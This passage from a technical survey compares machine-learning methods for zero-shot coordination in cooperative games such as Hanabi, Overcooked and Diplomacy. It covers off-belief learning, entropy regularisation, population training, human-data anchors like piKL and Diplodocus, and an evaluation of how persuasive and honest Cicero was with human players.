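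*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people each played with two of eight bots. This time SmartBot and the Other-Play bot received similar teamwork ratings, perhaps because fewer of the participants were experienced players. Agents trained with off-belief learning, a later method, were among the most popular, so people don't object to learned partners as such.

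The team's score was only weakly correlated with how people rated the teamwork (0.35). Without a bot that moved at random, the correlation fell to 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Of the eight bots, the Other-Play bot had the best average score when paired with other kinds of bot, but average scores in these pairings had no significant relation to people's ratings once the random bot was excluded.

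Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a bot playing a card, 43% were for cards the bot should have known were unplayable. The Other-Play bot made this kind of move relatively often, which may partly explain its low ratings. A wrong play doesn't directly lower the score if the team has a life to spare and doesn't need the card, so training only for score gives a bot little reason to avoid a move that makes its partner stop trusting it.

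## Can self-play be repaired without human data?

Other-Play works only if the designer can list the game's symmetries, and it leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. Later repairs need neither such a list nor records of human games. Each removes a different cause of miscoordination, and how well it works depends on the partner. The easiest partner is another seed, meaning a second run of the same program from a different random start. Agents trained with another algorithm are usually harder to play with, and people may be harder still.

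### Reading nothing into a partner's moves

A convention works because players infer something from each other's past moves. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, remove that inference. They illustrate the method with a small signalling game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can do one of the following:

- turn a light on or leave it off, which costs nothing
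- pay 5 to remove a barrier, so that Bob sees the pet too
- end the game at once for a reward of 1

If the game continues, Bob can either guess the pet, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

Agents trained by self-play learn to signal with the light, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. Either code earns 10 when an agent plays with a copy of itself. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten separate runs, about half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10.

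In off-belief learning, each player assumes that a fixed, known policy $\pi_0$, such as random play, chose all the moves so far, and that the policy it is now learning, $\pi_1$, will choose all the later ones.

1. A random Alice is as likely to turn on the light for a cat as for a dog. The light therefore tells Bob nothing. Guessing is worth 0 on average and declining is worth 0.5, so Bob declines.
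2. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet whatever Alice's reasons were, and names it for 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to respond in this way. Using the light is worth 0.5, ending the game 1, and removing the barrier $10 - 5 = 5$, so Alice removes the barrier.

All the runs learned this policy and earned 5 with each other. In general, let $h$ be what a player has seen so far and $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ the probabilities of the possible true situations if $\pi_0$ had chosen the earlier moves. The value of an action $a$ and the resulting policy are

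$$Q(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\big[r(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(s')\big], \qquad \pi_1(a \mid h) \propto e^{Q(a \mid h)/T},$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V^{\pi_1}(s')$ is the value of the next situation if everyone then follows $\pi_1$, and $T$ is a small number that controls how strongly the policy favours the best action.

These equations have only one solution. The beliefs of the last player to move depend only on $\pi_0$, and they determine that player's policy. That policy determines the values for the player who moves before, and so on back to the first move. In self-play, Bob's beliefs depend on a policy that Alice is still learning, so both codes for the light are self-consistent.

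The argument requires players to take turns. In the driving game, both drivers move at the same time, so there is no earlier move to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. A designer can impose an order in which the second driver chooses without seeing the first driver's choice. The second driver then assumes that the first chose at random, and so tosses a coin. The first driver can do no better than toss one too. The result is unique, but the drivers match only half the time.

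In Hanabi, agents trained this way averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents trained from other seeds, without using any conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure with this policy as the new $\pi_0$, so the next level could assume a partner's hints were meant to help. The fourth level averaged 24.10 with copies and 23.76 with agents from other seeds. In practice, the policy at each level is only approximately unique, because a second network has to estimate the hidden cards. Even in the game with the pet, higher levels began to differ between runs because errors about rare situations grew from one level to the next.

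### Building up responses in steps

Off-belief learning resembles level-k reasoning, an older idea from behavioural economics. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. Starting from random play is meant to keep arbitrary conventions out.

This can fail because a level-1 player expects the partner to go on acting at random. In the game with the pet, a random Bob is as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one even after seeing the pet. Removing the barrier is then worth

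$$\frac{10 - 10 + 0.5}{3} - 5 \approx -4.8,$$

so Alice ends the game. Higher levels in Hu and colleagues' experiment went on to use the light as an arbitrary code.

The method did much better in Hanabi after Cui, Hu and colleagues changed the training schedule in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). Under their original schedule, they trained one level at a time, for 24 hours each. The level-5 agents averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other seeds. With those unfamiliar partners, they lost all their lives in about 20% of games, though this varied greatly between runs. They had usually rated the fatal move as good, which suggests they were in positions they had not learned to judge.

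Cui and colleagues then trained all the levels at the same time, so each agent's partner kept changing. The two scores became 23.47 and 23.16. A changing partner is less predictable, so an agent gains less by learning its habits and more by using the hints' literal meaning. The researchers also trained a final agent to respond to all the levels at once.

The next table gives the methods' average scores with different partners. One partner mostly hints colours and another mostly hints ranks, and both were trained with versions of Other-Play. The last partner is a network that imitates human players, trained on 208,974 games from a board game website. None of the methods in the table learned from those games.

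| Method | Another seed | Colour-hinting agent | Rank-hinting agent | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| **Level-k, one level at a time** | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| **Level-k, all levels together** | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| **The same, with a final agent** | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

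Hu and colleagues had reported 16.76 for off-belief learning when paired with the imitation network, slightly above the best score here, so the two methods are about equal on that test. Both scored nearly twice as high as Other-Play, although Other-Play was only about two points behind when agents were paired with others trained from different seeds.

### Practising with many different partners

An agent may also fail with strangers because it has trained with only one kind of partner. Population methods first train a varied group of partners, then train an agent to do well with all of them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues called their version fictitious co-play. Their partners came from separate self-play runs and included earlier, less skilled versions saved during training. They tested the agent with people in Overcooked, a video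 game in which two cooks share a kitchen. It scored higher than self-play agents, and people preferred playing with it.

The method depends on the partners behaving differently. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a large population efficiently by having the partners share most of one network. They also penalised partners for choosing the same action in the same situation. Without the penalty, the partners soon behaved almost identically, and the main agent did worse with unfamiliar partners even though its training scores were high.

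Adding partners to the population helped only up to a point. In five-player Hanabi, the average score with agents from other algorithms rose from 6.18 with two partners to 11.35 with five, was 11.39 with eight, and fell to 9.10 with fifteen.

Hui and colleagues' results for two-player Hanabi show why it isn't enough to test an agent with partners trained by the same algorithm from different random seeds. The researchers paired each agent with such partners and with 40 agents from four self-play algorithms that aren't designed for playing with strangers.

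| Method | Another seed | Agents from other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| **Other-Play** | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| **Population of five** | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning was the best method in one column and the worst in the other. Yet it had scored 21.78 with the colour-hinting agent, which also came from another algorithm. The partners' hints probably explain the difference. The colour-hinting agent points out cards that its partner should play, which an off-belief agent can understand, but ordinary self-play agents often use arbitrary codes. The population method also has an advantage in this test because its practice partners learned to play well among themselves, much as the 40 test partners did.

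### Does ordinary self-play have to fail in Hanabi?

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that Hanabi may not need a special method. They trained agents by self-play with PPO, which had rarely found the stag equilibrium, and changed only the size of the bonus for acting at random.

Programmers usually include a small bonus of this kind so that a program keeps trying different actions. It depends on the policy's entropy,

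$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid h)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\log \pi(a \mid h),$$

which is zero if the policy always chooses the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. With $J$ as the self-play score, training moves the policy in the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla H(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t))\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $\alpha$, the entropy coefficient, sets the size of the bonus.

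Forkel and colleagues proved that every finite cooperative game has a threshold for $\alpha$. Above it, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and swapping labels that the rules treat alike leaves this policy unchanged. Policies from separate runs therefore play together exactly as well as copies of a single policy do, and nobody has to list the game's symmetries.

The theorem assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps and that the policy stores a separate set of probabilities for every situation. An earlier version also covered training on noisy samples of play, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew it. They still believe that result is true. Hanabi agents use neural networks and sampled games, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about them.

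A game with three actions shows how the bonus works. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner: first action | Partner: second action | Partner: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second action** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third action** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play ends with both players choosing the first action or both choosing the second, for a payoff of 2. Programs from separate runs then earn 2 half the time and −2 half the time, which averages 0. They would have earned 1 by choosing the third action.

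With the bonus, training stops when each action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's average payoff. Suppose each player chooses the third action with probability $r$ and divides the rest equally between the other two. The first and second actions then have an average payoff of $r$ each and the third has an average payoff of 1, so the third is the most likely. For $\alpha = 1.2$, the third action has a probability of about 0.44 and the others about 0.28 each.

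Suppose the partner happens to choose the first action one percentage point more often than the second. The first action is then worth 0.04 more. With the bonus included, the best reply at $\alpha = 1.2$ is to favour the first action by only about 0.93 points, so the preference dies out. At $\alpha = 1$ the best reply is to favour it by about 1.08 points, so the preference grows. This agrees with experiments by Forkel and colleagues, who found the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

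Players who act this randomly earn only about 0.69 on average. So after training, the researchers make each player always choose its most likely action, which here is the third action and earns 1 with every partner.

The effect in Hanabi was very large. The next table gives average scores for the simpler of the two network designs with memory that Forkel and colleagues tested. The higher coefficient was 0.05, except with five players, where it was 0.08.

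| Players | Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| **3** | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| **4** | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| **5** | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 is slightly better than the 24.30 from the researchers' own version of off-belief learning, which took several times as long to train. Each average comes from only four or five runs, but the score differences between the two coefficients are far too large to be due to chance. The team chose 0.05 using earlier two-player runs and then trained new agents for the final test, so the result is unlikely to reflect a lucky choice.

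The earlier Hanabi failures therefore show that self-play can produce incompatible agents, but not that it must. However, a researcher who chose the coefficient by self-play score would have picked 0.01 for every number of players, and the resulting four-player agents would have scored almost nothing with partners they hadn't trained with. The result also doesn't show how to repair SAD, which averaged 2.52 in cross-play in Hu and colleagues' earlier tests, because SAD learns the values of actions and doesn't use this bonus.

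The agents paired in these tests had not trained together, but they had all learned by the same method. Agents trained with different coefficients also played together almost perfectly if both coefficients were high and not too far apart. Networks without memory needed a much higher coefficient, perhaps because an agent that sees only the latest hint has to rely on more specialised codes.

The form of the bonus matters too, because some methods also reward a player for reaching situations where later choices will be random. Suppose every payoff of 2 in the game above were followed by an extra round with ten actions that all earn nothing. Matching on the first or second action would then lead to a large bonus, so raising the coefficient would strengthen the incentive to form an arbitrary convention.

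### When more randomness doesn't help

A coefficient high enough to prevent arbitrary conventions may also make useful cooperation too unreliable. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the game with the pet in which declining to guess gives a reward of 1. A high coefficient leads to the best policy that doesn't depend on a code if removing the barrier reduces the reward by 3, but no coefficient does if removing it reduces the reward by 8.

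The light stays meaningless only if the coefficient is above about 8. At 8.1, Bob names the pet correctly only about 71% of the time even when he can see it, because the bonus makes his choice partly random. Removing the barrier is then worth about 6.7 before the penalty, instead of 10. With a penalty of 3, this still beats the 1 that Alice gets for ending the game, but with a penalty of 8 it is a loss. At the higher penalty, Alice would prefer removing the barrier only if the coefficient were below about 4, where the players would already have given the light a meaning.

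Off-belief learning avoids this problem because Alice can assume that Bob will act sensibly later. Removing the barrier is then worth $10 - 8 = 2$, and each of the two alternatives is worth 1.

A high coefficient also fails in the lever game, but for a different reason. If the partner chooses among the ten levers almost at random, each of the nine equal levers is worth about 0.1 and the tenth about 0.09, so the program chooses the tenth least often. Other-Play learns to choose the tenth lever, while a high coefficient only stops the program from favoring one of the nine equal levers over the other eight.

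In Treutlein and colleagues' game with two levers and two rounds, Other-Play learned two incompatible plans, one that repeats a successful choice and one that switches. A high enough coefficient removes this conflict only by removing both plans. If the partner acts at random in both rounds, every action is worth 0, so training leads only to random play. Copies of this policy then average 0 instead of the 0.5 they would average with either plan.

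The same trade-off appears in larger games. In Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively. In several Overcooked kitchens, however, cross-play kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.5, far above the usual range.

In October 2026, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026) tested high coefficients on three more games. In the simplest, two players point at any of five cards for seven steps and then each privately choose one, scoring 1 if they match. No high coefficient they tried, even 100,000, made agents do better than chance when paired with agents trained from other seeds. This result is weak evidence about the method, because the players could not see where their partners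 were pointing. With nothing to tell the five cards apart, agents trained separately can't expect to match more than one time in five.

The other two games are fairer tests. In one, two players collect apples that they can only pick up together. High coefficients improved both self-play and cross-play, but self-play scores always stayed somewhat higher. In a version of Overcooked where only one cook knows the recipe, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at coefficients that badly damaged self-play. The best setting for cross-play averaged 125.3 there, while another setting reached 120.6 in cross-play and 208.6 in self-play.

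Benintendi and colleagues propose adding a signal for agents to coordinate on. Their agents, trained with Other-Play, can see which part of the scene their partner's network is attending to, and training rewards them for attending to the same objects. In the card game, this raised the average score with partners from other seeds to 0.82. Agents that have never played together can settle on a card during the game, as people do by following each other's gaze. In the Overcooked test, the method averaged 132.2 against 125.3, but the margin of error on the 125.3 is too wide to show an improvement. The method also requires both designers to agree beforehand to build agents that share this signal.

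### Describing the game in words

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, changed how the game is represented to the agent but not the agent's objective. Hanabi programs usually receive the state of the game as a long string of ones and zeros, with separate positions for each colour and player. Their agent, R3D2, receives a written description of the cards, hints and tokens, along with each possible action as text, such as "reveal blue" to a particular player. It estimates the value of each action and learns by ordinary self-play.

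In the two-player game, R3D2 scored about as well with other seeds as with its own copies. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes symmetries easier to learn because swapping two colours changes only a few words. A version that read the state as text but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse with other seeds, so both changes seem to matter. Because the descriptions have the same form for any number of players, one version could also learn the two- to five-player games together.

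R3D2 also scored higher than off-belief agents when paired with ordinary self-play agents, and off-belief agents scored higher with R3D2 than with agents from the other methods tested. The study used only three runs per method. All the R3D2 runs started from the same small language model, which had learned from human writing but not from Hanabi games, so some of their compatibility with each other may come from that shared starting point.

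### Other people's code, and people

Wolski and colleagues found almost no loss in performance when they paired versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network type and depth, initial settings, and whether the learning rate fell during training. One team produced all the versions by changing known options, so the test doesn't cover two teams interpreting the same description differently. The researchers also leave open whether off-belief learning would be as robust to such differences.

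There is much less evidence about how these methods perform with human partners. People played Overcooked with agents trained by fictitious co-play, and participants in Siu and colleagues' larger Hanabi experiment rated off-belief agents among the best partners. The results for high entropy coefficients and R3D2 come from games between programs.

The imitation network gives some idea of how the Hanabi methods might do with people. The best of them scored between 16 and 17 with it, about seven points less than with other seeds. But some of that gap may be due to the imitation network's weak play. In the three-player game, it averaged only 17.46 with copies of itself, and the best off-belief agents averaged 14.09 with it.

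## What does human data add to self-play?

Records of human games could show an agent which conventions people follow. The obvious way to use them is to train a network to imitate people and then improve it by self-play, but this does not ensure that the network keeps those conventions, because self-play rewards it only for succeeding with copies of itself.

### Starting from human play isn't enough

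The Diplomacy agent that began with human games scored lower among human-like agents the longer it trained. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, measured the same kind of drift in Hanabi. They trained a network on human games until it predicted 67% of people's actions in games it hadn't seen. They then ran self-play from this network several times, each time with a different weight on the penalty for departing from it. A weight of 0 means no penalty, and at a weight of 1 only the penalty would count.

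| Penalty weight | Human actions predicted | Perfect scores in 5,000 games with a copy | Zero scores in the same games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| **0.01** | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| **0.08** | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| **0.20** | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| **0.70** | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without a penalty, self-play halved the agent's accuracy. The agent scored higher with copies of itself than the imitation network did with its own copies (19.53 on average), but it did badly with the imitation network, the network it had started from.

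A moderate penalty also made the agents stronger. The people in the two-player games averaged 23.09 points, so their conventions were good, and self-play could improve on them while staying close to them. Agents trained with the heaviest penalty showed some of the imitation network's weaknesses, such as losing all the team's lives in some games.

### A few observations can pick out a convention

An agent may need very little data if it only has to find out which of a few conventions the other agents follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested this with a traffic game. Ten agents drive around a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Two conventions emerged across 20 self-play runs, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent from a left-driving run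 did badly among nine from a right-driving run.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave the learner a small set $D$ of observations from the group it was going to join. Each observation is a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that an agent took in it. Training maximises

$$\text{self-play payoff} + w\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $w$ sets how much the observations count. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for the new agent to learn the group's convention. Imitating those 20 actions without self-play produced a hopeless driver. The observations only had to settle left or right, and self-play could learn the rest of driving from the rules.

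A second game had many more conventions. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which must go there. There are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so speakers and listeners from separate training runs rarely communicated successfully. Imitation alone was enough for a new speaker, which has only three symbols to learn. Imitation alone failed for a new listener, which must also learn to move, but combining it with self-play succeeded with fairly few observations.

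The third game was a stag hunt on a grid, where ordinary training never led to joint hunting. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the payoffs while training one partner so that it learned to hunt stag. When they gave a new learner observations of this partner, it often learned to hunt stag in the original game. It then earned more than agents that had trained together without observations. So human data might help agents reach equilibria that self-play would miss, as well as choose among those it would find.

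Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved that observations help in a simplified setting where each player repeatedly switches to a best response. The proof covers games in which the payoff from following a convention rises the more closely one's partner follows it. In these games, setting the starting policies to match the observed actions never shrinks the convention's basin of attraction, and some observations enlarge it.

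Forcing players to match the observations throughout training is riskier. Suppose five players choose A or B and each earns the number of others who chose the same. If one player must always choose A, the other four can settle on B. This split would not be an equilibrium if everyone were free to choose, because the player on A would switch to B. The researchers therefore recommend letting $w$ shrink to zero, although a constant $w$ caused no problems in their games.

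All the partners in these experiments were trained agents that followed one equilibrium. Human Diplomacy players differ from each other and make mistakes, so an agent playing with them needs a model of how people play as well as a few clues about which equilibrium they are playing.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which uses a full model of human play as an anchor policy. The anchor $\tau$ is a network that imitates people and stays fixed. Each player then looks for a policy that earns a high payoff without moving far from the anchor:

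$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the method's name. It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the divergence gets.

In Diplomacy, piKL takes the place of regret matching in a search like SearchBot's. In each imaginary round, it gives action $a$ a probability proportional to

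$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's average payoff so far and $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. In the limit, this becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6. The odds on the first action are

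$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times e^{(0.5-0.6)/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent still makes the usual human choice about 77% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it makes that choice about once in 2,500 turns. The two actions are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.046.

If two actions are worth the same, the agent chooses between them exactly as people do, whatever $\lambda$ is. An agent needs this when several conventions work equally well. In the driving game, suppose the anchor keeps left 90% of the time. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.18, the only stable result is both drivers nearly always keeping left. With a smaller $\lambda$, keeping right is also stable, because a driver loses too much by following the anchor when the other driver keeps right. Training that starts at the anchor will still lead both drivers to keep left.

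Jacob and colleagues proved that in any game, as regret approaches zero, the divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible payoff divided by $\lambda$. They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies are close to an equilibrium, with an error that grows with $\lambda$. Neither theorem guarantees that a policy will score well when it plays with six strangers.

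The method first had to predict people well. In chess and Go, networks that only imitate people play worse than the people they imitate, probably because they don't look ahead. Jacob and colleagues added a search that stays close to the imitation network. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1950 and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The search also won more than 85% of games against the imitation networks. Strong players seem to plan from a set of habits, so a model with both fits them better than one with habits alone.

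In Diplomacy, piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much as that network. The benefit over other search methods was small. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL with $\lambda = 0.001$ averaged 32.9% and a similar search without the penalty averaged 31.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. Both programs considered only the 30 or so actions that were most likely under the imitation network, and both used a value network trained on human games. A program that searches with human-trained networks is already fairly close to human play. The penalty should matter more when self-play retrains those networks, because the drift away from human play can then build up.

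### Why Diplodocus doesn't play the way it expects others to

Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues presented in 2022, uses piKL inside DORA's training loop. While DORA learned from games among unrestricted copies of itself, Diplodocus learned from games in which the players stayed near a fixed human anchor. Its value network therefore estimates how a game will go if everyone plays well and roughly like a person.

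People differ in how readily they depart from habit, so a single $\lambda$ describes them badly. Diplodocus instead gives each player a range of values. During a game, it treats 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 as equally likely for every player, including itself, and looks for an equilibrium on that basis. It then chooses its own action with $\lambda = 0.0001$.

In the example with the 90% habit, if the unusual action is better by 0.1, only a player with $\lambda = 0.1$ will usually stick to the habit. If it is better by 0.001, all but the players with the lowest $\lambda$ will usually stick to it. Diplodocus therefore predicts that people will tend to follow their habits when the alternative is only slightly better and abandon them when it is much better. Diplodocus itself takes the better action in both cases. It has to predict the other players accurately, but copying their mistakes would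 not help it, and they don't know which kind of player it is.

On the first turn, Bakhtin and colleagues use larger values of $\lambda$ throughout, and Diplodocus plays with $\lambda = 0.01$, which makes its openings about as varied as people's.

A simpler idea is to assume that everyone else plays exactly like the imitation network and to learn the best response. The researchers trained an agent called BRBot this way. But people make fewer blunders than a network that imitates them, so BRBot learns to rely on mistakes that human opponents won't make.

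They also retrained DORA and two agents that began with human networks, using the same network design for all three. The next table gives each agent's average score in a pool of eight human-like programs (standard error 1 point) and in games with people.

| Agent | Use of human games | Score in the pool | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | anchor, $\lambda$ of 0.01 or 0.1 in training | 28% | 27% ± 4 |
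| **Diplodocus-Low** | anchor, $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or 0.1 in training | 29% | 26% ± 4 |
| **BRBot** | best response to imitation | 18% | 23% ± 4 |
| **Human start, human candidate actions** | starting networks and choice of actions in training | 20% | – |
| **Human start only** | starting networks | 15% | – |
| **DORA** | none | 13% | 13% ± 3 |

In the pool of eight programs, starting from networks trained on human play gained only about 2 points over starting from scratch, while the human anchor gained about 15. The comparison somewhat favours Diplodocus, because five of the eight programs used the same kind of search with a human anchor.

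The games with people didn't have this bias. In a tournament of 200 games, each game had one agent and six people, drawn from a pool of 62 that ranged from beginners to experts. Each of the four agents played 50 games. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to collude against it.

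DORA scored 14 points less than Diplodocus-High, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, and slightly less than an equal share of 14.3%. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than the margin of error. The tournament therefore shows that an agent with human data did much better among people than one without, but it doesn't show that an anchor beats a best response to imitation. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the pool. The tournament also didn't include an agent that used human play only as a starting point.

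Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. The closest person averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have beaten the best human players. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

The three experts who reviewed DORA's games each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about the individual agents. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and thought Diplodocus-High put little effort into cooperation, while another called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". BRBot kept trying to signal friendship, but often with useless support orders or with offers to every neighbour at once, which is about the same as making no offer.

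### Did Cicero cooperate?

In versions of Diplomacy where players can talk, an agent needs human data just to be understood. Cicero, which Meta AI presented in 2022, combines planning that stays near human play with a language model that writes messages to fit the plan. According to Meta AI, it played 40 games with 82 people in an online league, sent an average of 130 messages per game and scored more than twice its opponents' average. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

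These scores don't show how much Cicero gained from talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games and told the players in advance that they would face a program. Cicero won 20, but each game had only two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99 of the 168 seats. Cicero would have won about 14 games even if all the players had been equally good, and the copies also had the advantage of partners with the same training.

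To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended orders before the players talked. A message counted as persuasive if it suggested an order that the other player hadn't planned but then gave. People and Cicero suggested unplanned orders about equally often per message, but people persuaded other people 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero.

Yet Cicero kept its word more often than people did. It broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people broke one in 1.5% of their messages to each other. These figures are rough, because the program that detected broken commitments was right only about half the time when it flagged one. People still suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of each other's. They also lied more to Cicero, in 5.3% of their messages to it compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other.

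Whether Cicero cooperated well depends partly on what one means by cooperation, because it was more reliable than people but less able to change other players' plans. Some of this difficulty may come from the set-up, since players who know that a program is playing have a reason to distrust anyone who sounds like one. They got better at spotting Cicero as each game went on.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with only three able to send messages. Replacing random messages with meaningful ones gained at most about 0.2 supply centres, well within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. This suggests that tactics account for most of Cicero's strength. But copies already share expectations about how to play, so they have less need to talk than strangers do.

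### How much human data does Hanabi need?

The Diplomacy agents could learn from many thousands of human games, but most tasks have far fewer records. In their Hanabi challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues published only 3,079 games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three) and asked how well an agent could learn from them to play with people.

Their test partners are programs called human proxies. They built these from a private collection of 147,621 games, first by imitation and then by self-play with a penalty for deviating from the imitation network's play. With three players, the imitation networks lost all their lives in 66% to 76% of games, because one mistake led to positions that did not appear in the human games. After self-play, the proxies did so in less than 0.4% of games and predicted people's actions only slightly less well.

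The next table gives average scores with the proxies. Best response to imitation appears twice, once with the published games and once with the private collection.

| Method | Human games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning** | none | 21.04 | – |
| **Fictitious co-play** | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| **Other-Play** | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
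| **Imitation** | published | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| **Self-play with a penalty** | published | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| **Best response to imitation** | published | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| **Best response to imitation** | private | 22.59 | 18.80 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning beat every method that used the published games, although it used no human data. A small set of human games is a poor basis for regularizing an agent, because a network trained to imitate them may play badly. The network that imitated the published games averaged only 2.12 points with the proxies, so penalizing an agent for deviating from it keeps the agent close to a player that loses most of its games.

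With the private collection, the best response averaged 22.59, almost the same as the proxies do with each other (22.76). Using human data can therefore beat the best method without it, but in this test the gain was only about 1.5 points and took around 100,000 games. The benefit may be larger with three players, where more data raised the best response's score by almost 7 points. Dizdarević and colleagues couldn't compare that score with off-belief learning because they had no three-player agent trained with that method.

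The proxies probably favour agents with access to the private collection, since both learned from the same games. Those games all come from players who follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of Hanabi techniques. People who learned without these conventions might be easier or harder for each method to play with. Dizdarević and colleagues haven't yet tested the proxies with people.

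### Do language models already have the anchor?

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it plays its first game. From this it learns English, and it may also learn that people meet at Grand Central Station or what a Hanabi hint usually means. Perhaps this training can serve as an anchor without any records of the particular game.

Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, by describing each position in words and asking for a move. With three players it averaged 14.38, slightly above every method that learned from the published games. With two players it averaged 5.43 and scored zero in at least half its games. Adding a basic version of the H-Group conventions to the instructions raised the two-player average to 9.91 but barely changed the three-player average (14.62).

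The model clearly had some ability to cooperate with human-like partners, but it couldn't apply a written convention reliably. These results come from only 100 games per setting. At one point, the published instructions for the three-player game also list three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, which may have lowered the model's score. Written conventions helped more in the experiments by Chirra and colleagues, where language models used them to write programs that played the game.

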